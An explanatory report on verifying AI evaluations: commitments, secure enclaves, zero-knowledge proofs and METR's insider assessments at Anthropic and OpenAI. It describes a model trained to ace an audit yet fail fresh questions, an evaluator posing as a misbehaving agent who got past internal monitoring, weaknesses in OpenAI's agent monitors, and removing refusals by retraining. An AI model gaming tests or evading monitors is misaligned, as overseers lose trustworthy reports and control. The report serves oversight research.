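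### Reading the test in a secure room

A developer can also invite outsiders to read the test under supervision. For the hospital model, a pharmacist would sign a confidentiality agreement, hand over any phone and read the 500 questions, replies and grades on a computer with no internet connection. Before the pharmacist left the room, the developer would check the pharmacist's notes for secrets. The pharmacist would then publish a conclusion.

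This arrangement is the most useful one for judging whether a secret test measures the right thing. The pharmacist could notice, for example, that no question involved an incomplete prescription. But the developer chooses the reviewer and could leave out embarrassing replies. The developer should let the reviewer pick replies at random from a complete log, and should be able to remove secrets from the reviewer's notes but not criticism.

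Epoch AI has done something similar by asking problem authors about models' solutions. One author found that two solutions were valid but used numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended. In another case, GPT-5.4 Pro appeared to have found a 2011 paper, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the work. A reader who saw only the score would have credited the model with more original reasoning than it had done. Glazer acknowledges that secrecy makes such results harder for the public to interpret and has suggested publishing the authors' comments as a partial remedy.

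### Committing to a plan before the run

A cryptographic commitment lets a developer prove later that it had fixed a document in advance. Suppose the hospital model's developer writes this plan:

> 500 questions, one try each, exact matching, pass mark 85%.

Before a test, a developer can run its written test plan, including the pass mark, through a hash function, which turns any document into a short fingerprint. It then posts the fingerprint on a dated public register. After the test, it publishes the plan, and anyone can hash the text and compare the result with the posted fingerprint. If the developer had lowered the pass mark in the plan to 80% after seeing the score, the fingerprints wouldn't match.

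*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes the two properties a commitment needs. It must be "binding", so that nobody can feasibly find another document that matches it, and "hiding", so that it reveals nothing about the contents. A plain hash of a short plan is not enough to hide its contents. A rival who guessed everything but the pass mark could hash the plan with each whole percentage from 0 to 100 and see which hash matched. The developer therefore adds a long random number to the plan before hashing it and reveals the number with the plan.

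The plan could still be poor. A pass mark of 85% may be too low for a hospital, even if the developer set it in advance. The developer could also have run the test privately before registering the plan, or registered ten plans and revealed only the one its model passed. A register that lists every commitment under the developer's name would expose unrevealed plans, but not secret trial runs. Ghosh and colleagues include preregistration in their framework for reporting evaluations but leave the records to separate systems.

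### Secure hardware

Secure hardware lets an evaluator use secret questions on a secret model. It relies on an enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory and can produce a signed record of the software it is running. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the procedure:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a test, and one of them rents an enclave from a cloud company. That party can switch it off but has no other special powers.
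2. Each checks the signed record against the software it expects.
3. The developer uploads the model's weights and the evaluator uploads the questions, both encrypted, along with the code to run them.
4. Each reviews and approves the other's code. Either can hide parts of its code if software confirms that those parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
5. The enclave runs the test and releases the results to whoever the two parties agreed should see them.

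Google DeepMind (2026) announced the first such test of a proprietary, "frontier class" model on August 27. AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, and Singapore's AI safety institute each tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with their own secret prompts. AVERI's prompts came from the unused reserve of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, and covered subjects such as weapons and self-harm. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes the software that coordinated the work. A 2024 trial had used only GPT-2, a small, outdated model, and five rows of data.

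The method adds little computing overhead. Trask and colleagues put it below 5%, citing the chip maker NVIDIA, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) gives less than 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion. Legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing. However, the pilot needed only one 80-gigabyte chip, and the team has not yet extended the method to the groups of chips that the largest models require.

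Normally, the chip maker and the cloud company would have to collude to break the protection. In the pilot, Google owned the model, ran the cloud, and signed and verified the enclave's record. AVERI also couldn't inspect all of the code, because replacing Gemini's proprietary components would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement. The pilot is good evidence that the method is practical, but an evaluator that distrusted Google would have had reason to refuse. Most of the paper's writers work at Google or OpenMined, though they disclose these gaps.

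The paper reports no scores, so readers learn nothing from it about Gemini's safety. MLCommons warns that even a good score on AILuminate does not mean a model is safe, and notes that experts invented the prompts instead of collecting them from real users. A developer could also load a safer version of the model for the test than the one it sells, so it would need to prove separately that customers get the same weights.

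### Proving that a score is correct

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that it calculated a score correctly without revealing the model's weights. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the auditor knows the model's architecture, the test material, the claimed result and a commitment to the weights, but not the weights themselves or the model's internal calculations. The auditor can check the proof without rerunning the test or trusting the developer's hardware, but the developer sees the test questions.

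Luck and colleagues show that a developer who sees the questions before committing to a model can design training data that makes the model do well on those questions and badly on others. In one of their experiments, a model could pass an audit with over 99% accuracy and then score below 30% on fresh questions of the same kind. The proof would still be valid, since the model did get 99% on the audit. Six of the nine recent schemes they reviewed were at least partly vulnerable.

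To fix this, the developer commits to its weights first, and the auditor then draws questions the developer has never seen. Once the developer has seen them, the auditor needs new ones for the next model. With an enclave, the auditor can reuse questions, which helps considerably when experts have to write them.

Proofs also take much more computation. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) calls them computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters. *Beyond Training* (2026) found demonstrations only on small models and no product from the four vendors it examined. These assessments may be too pessimistic for short tests. Pogorelec's article on FlashProve, Anthropic's prototype for proving which model wrote a reply, gives a speed of about 110 tokens per second on one chip for a model with 400 billion weights. At that speed,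 proving 500 replies of 1,000 tokens each would take about 76 minutes. If the model reasoned for 50,000 tokens per question, the proof would take about 63 hours. The developer would also have to prove the grading, which is easy for exact matching but takes a lot of computation if another model is the grader. Even a valid proof that the hospital model scored 86% on dose arithmetic wouldn't show how it handles an incomplete prescription.

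## Giving outside evaluators access to models and company records

A proof or a secure computer can confirm a score, but not that the developer ran the right tests and published all the results. Outside evaluators can check that only if the developer lets them examine the model, the company's records, or both. In 2026 a few developers began to give evaluators nearly the same access as their own employees. The most ambitious of these assessments found that Anthropic's AI development had roughly doubled in speed, but Anthropic removed most of the best evidence before publication.

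### What each level of access reveals

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send prompts and read the replies. White-box access adds the model's weights and internal calculations. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about the model, such as how the developer trained it and the results of the developer's own tests. The table applies these categories to the invented hospital model and adds access to a version without safeguards, which some evaluators already receive.

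| Access | What the evaluator gets | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The replies customers get | How often the model gives wrong doses in ordinary use |
| Version without safeguards | Replies with the filters off and little or no training to refuse | Dangerous knowledge that refusals normally hide |
| Model internals | Weights and internal calculations; the ability to retrain the model | Weaknesses that an evaluator would be unlikely to find by trying prompts |
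| Documents and staff | Training records, test logs and interviews | Failed tests and rejected variants that the system card omits |

With a version that has no safeguards, an evaluator can test whether a model that refuses to explain how to make a poison could explain it correctly. With access to the model's internals, the evaluator can calculate how each small change to a prompt affects the chance of a forbidden reply, and use a program to search for a prompt that produces one. The evaluator can also retrain the model on a few harmful examples. If its refusals disappear within an hour, anyone who stole the weights could remove them just as easily.

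For other questions, records are more useful than the model. Only the developer's logs could show that it tested 40 variants when it claimed to have tested 12. Casper and colleagues also argued that auditors should disclose what access they had, because finding no problems is weak evidence if the auditor had little access.

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, provides a good example of such disclosure in its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1. METR (2026) reports relying mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own, with the model's reasoning visible. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text for the system card, so the summary deserves less weight than a report whose wording METR alone controlled.

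### Protection for researchers without a contract

Most outside researchers have access only to the public interface, and a developer's terms of service may forbid the tests they want to run. A researcher testing whether the hospital model would recommend a lethal dose has to ask it for one, and the developer's software may flag the request as an attempt to poison someone. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked developers to promise not to sue or suspend the accounts of people who test models in good faith.

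The promise about accounts is harder to keep, since a criminal can claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggested letting trusted outside bodies, such as universities, vet applicants. This would also make it harder for a developer to favor friendly researchers.

US law only partly protects outside evaluators. In 2022 the Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge people under the main federal anti-hacking law for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and a study of whether a model gives worse advice to patients with foreign names may not count as security research.

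Evaluators with a contract have permission to test, but they usually accept limits on what they can publish. They may also lack the protection that California's SB 53 gives to employees who report violations, because the developer doesn't employ them.

### How evaluators moved inside the companies

Anthropic gave METR more access over time. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both the redacted and unredacted drafts of its report. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and saw five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public. This access lets an outsider judge whether the withheld passages would change a reader's mind.

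METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might deliberately cause harm. The companies let METR test internal models and read the models' reasoning. They could decide which non-public evidence appeared in the public report, but METR says they had no editorial control. METR also stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

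Evaluators also began to test the companies' internal defenses. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI agent. The researcher got past the existing monitoring with modest effort. METR still concluded that this would be very hard for current models, because monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately.

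METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, carried out a three-week exercise at OpenAI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they found weaknesses in the system that monitored OpenAI's internal agents up to July 21. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this. Testing through ChatGPT could not have revealed these weaknesses, because customers never encounter the monitoring system.

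In September, Anthropic committed to stronger third-party assessment and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that METR staff had started to receive employee-like access. A Japanese news article, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), reports that six METR staff got company hardware, a place to work and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

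When a company redacts a METR report, METR wants the right to disclose the redaction and to state whether its findings depended significantly on the missing information. The company could still withhold a figure, but readers would know if something important was missing. These arrangements are voluntary, unlike the audits that Illinois will require from 2028, so a company can narrow them if it dislikes the direction of an investigation.

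### A staff survey that proved little

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. Part of its evidence was a survey of its own staff. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, from May 2026, lists the non-public material Anthropic shared, including the survey questions, details of follow-up with participants and an internal review of the report.

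METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's earlier research had found that answers to similar surveys are often badly calibrated.

Suppose a company asks 15 employees whether its model could replace a junior researcher, and 14 say no while one doesn't answer. If the company reports 15 noes, it may have counted the only person who thought the model could as a no. Even if all 15 were randomly chosen and did say no, up to about 18% of the whole staff could still say yes.

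METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared later, including its own tests of the model. If METR had published only its verdict, readers would have learned that an independent evaluator agreed with Anthropic, but not that the company's argument was weak. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

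### METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration

METR examined that possibility in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the data it received, which includes training metrics, the computing power used for different kinds of training, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model.

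*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. METR saw far more of Anthropic's records than most evaluators do, but without the models it couldn't rerun a benchmark to check one of the company's scores.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result. METR would not have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 or 3 times the old one. Part of the evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

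| Method | Growth in scores since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The 95% interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score, so it makes the estimate look more precise than it is. Brinsa reports that METR found most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, and at the low end there is hardly any acceleration. METR says the lower figure of 1.4 may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

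METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the rate of improvement doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, Anthropic's models would have improved at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. In informal polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence. Overall research may speed up by less, because researchers who set up experiments faster may still have to wait for chips to run them.

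The evaluators could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was accurate, but most readers probably wouldn't have guessed that the estimate was so close to two.

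The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause (Cotra, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). In its stock-market filing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed their early warning threshold.

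### What Anthropic redacted

METR could publish its main conclusions, but it states that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". A table in the assessment lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny describes the kinds of evidence METR had to leave out, shown here beside some of the evidence it published.

| Kind of evidence | What readers can see |
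|---|---|
| Combined benchmark scores | Growth rates, with a range for other assumptions |
| Staff polls and interviews | The average answer and some accounts of how work has changed |
| Key intermediate measures | Redacted |
| Estimates of algorithmic progress | Redacted |
| Details of bottlenecks and forecasts | Redacted |

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a company get the same ability from less computing power. Measuring it would help show whether Anthropic's researchers are finding better methods faster. Bottlenecks, such as a shortage of chips for experiments, could determine whether the acceleration continues. The public evidence therefore mostly covers how fast the models have improved, and much of the missing evidence concerns why they improved and what might happen next.

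Mowshowitz infers that METR has a stronger case than it could publish. That may be right, but METR warns that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Another evaluator might have reached a different estimate from the same records.

One dispute shows what outsiders lose. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing power for their experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which

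progress = (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If labor and compute both double, the extra labor alone would multiply progress by about 1.46 and the extra compute alone by about 1.37, which together double it. Some of the extra labor would come from new hires, so AI's direct share of the acceleration could easily be less than half. Tadepalli's estimate is also below 50%, compared with METR's 80%.

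METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle this, because computing power for experiments may have grown at a different rate. The answer also depends on whether AI should get credit for chips that Anthropic bought because AI had made its researchers faster. Monthly figures for the computing power Anthropic used for experiments would at least narrow the disagreement.

### Secrecy and the case for publishing evidence

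Anthropic says some information about its safety work could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It proposes sharing this information with evaluators, who can then give the public evidence and reasoned conclusions. It said the redactions in METR's assessment removed details that could accelerate other developers. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, made the same argument but acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

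The argument is stronger here than for most test results. Anyone who worries that AI is advancing too fast has reason not to publish how one company doubled its speed. But Anthropic could perhaps have published its estimate of algorithmic progress, or a rough range, without explaining the improvements behind it.

The argument is also weaker as a reason not to show the evidence to a few more people in confidence. On December 4, Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter to give a House of Commons committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify and called it "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess". Parliamentary committees can take evidence in private, and White doesn't explain in the letter why that would not have been enough. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting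 a report at all, but wants the US Congress to subpoena the company.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, not only their verdicts. Companies' current claims about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or disprove, so Cotra thinks outsiders should concentrate on producing evidence before they attempt audits. Publishing this evidence would let companies learn from one another's safety work, which they struggle to share privately for legal and social reasons. It would also let outside scientists, who have less to gain from fast progress, take part in setting standards, and let the public judge whether the evaluators were any good.

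Cotra concedes that redactions and limited time make full openness impossible. METR's August report on the attack by OpenAI's agents, for example, described its methods but did not include its prompts or code.

Cotra mainly wants companies to copy each other's safety methods, while Anthropic mainly wants to stop rivals from copying its research methods, so they disagree less than they might seem to. An evaluator could publish how often a company's monitors catch test attacks without revealing how the company trains its models. Disclosure is harder when the same information would help both the public and competitors. For example, a detailed account of a bottleneck could help the public judge how soon AI research might accelerate further, but it could also show a competitor which problem to solve first.

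Access doesn't guarantee useful results either, a point made in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). An evaluator could spend a month at the hospital model's developer and report only that its procedures seemed reasonable, from which a nurse would learn nothing about wrong doses. It would be better if the evaluator and developer published the questions before the work began and explained any changes afterwards. Midway through METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving its models and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this, but readers know about the dropped check only because METR disclosed it.

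### Whether the evaluators are independent

The fewer people who can see the evidence, the more a reader has to trust the evaluator. In the earlier example, passing the hidden test lowers the chance that a model is unsafe from 20% to about 5%. If there is a 10% chance that the evaluator would pass any model, a pass lowers the chance that the model is unsafe only to about 7%. If there is a 50% chance, a pass lowers it only to about 14%.

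Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment for its assessment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. One member of the METR team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

In a post on X, Bass (2026) alleges that organizations that fund METR depend on a foundation holding more than $7 billion in Anthropic stock, and concludes that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll". The funding claim is unverified, and even if true, it would show an indirect financial interest, not that Anthropic pays METR. The general concern is still reasonable, because an evaluator could comply with a ban on owning shares while its main donors held many. Evaluators could address this by publishing a list of their large donors and those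 donors' known holdings in AI companies.

Evaluators' dependence on companies for access may be a bigger problem than money. METR notes that criticizing a company's redactions could affect its future access to companies. An evaluator that expects to return next year has a reason to soften its report, even if nobody asks it to. A legal right of access would remove much of that pressure, and so would letting someone other than the company choose the evaluator.

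### Whether companies act on the findings

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) examines what happens after evaluators report a problem. Stephen Casper and three coauthors collected 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations. From 1,120 findings about frontier models, they selected 211 that concerned an identifiable model or developer and described a credible safety hazard, using developers' own safety frameworks as the standard. They classified 179 of these as significant risks.

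They found no adequate public response from the company for 154 of the 179, or 86%. An adequate response was a specific and proportionate fix, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, that the company publicly linked to the finding. Governments did little more. The researchers found some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action.

The 86% is based on what companies acknowledge in public, so it probably overstates how often they do nothing. A company may fix a flaw quietly to avoid embarrassment or to keep attackers from learning about it, or it may fix the flaw in its next model without naming the evaluator who found it. But even if companies had secretly fixed half of the 154, they would still have left 77 significant risks, or 43% of the total, unfixed, and outsiders couldn't tell which ones.

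Casper and colleagues compare AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance. They conclude that formal rules for access, company responses, repairs and follow-up checks could make companies respond more consistently. A modest version would require a developer to answer each serious finding in writing by a set deadline, stating what it changed or why it changed nothing. The evaluator could then retest the model. OpenAI, for example, would let METR and Redwood check whether its monitoring fixes work.
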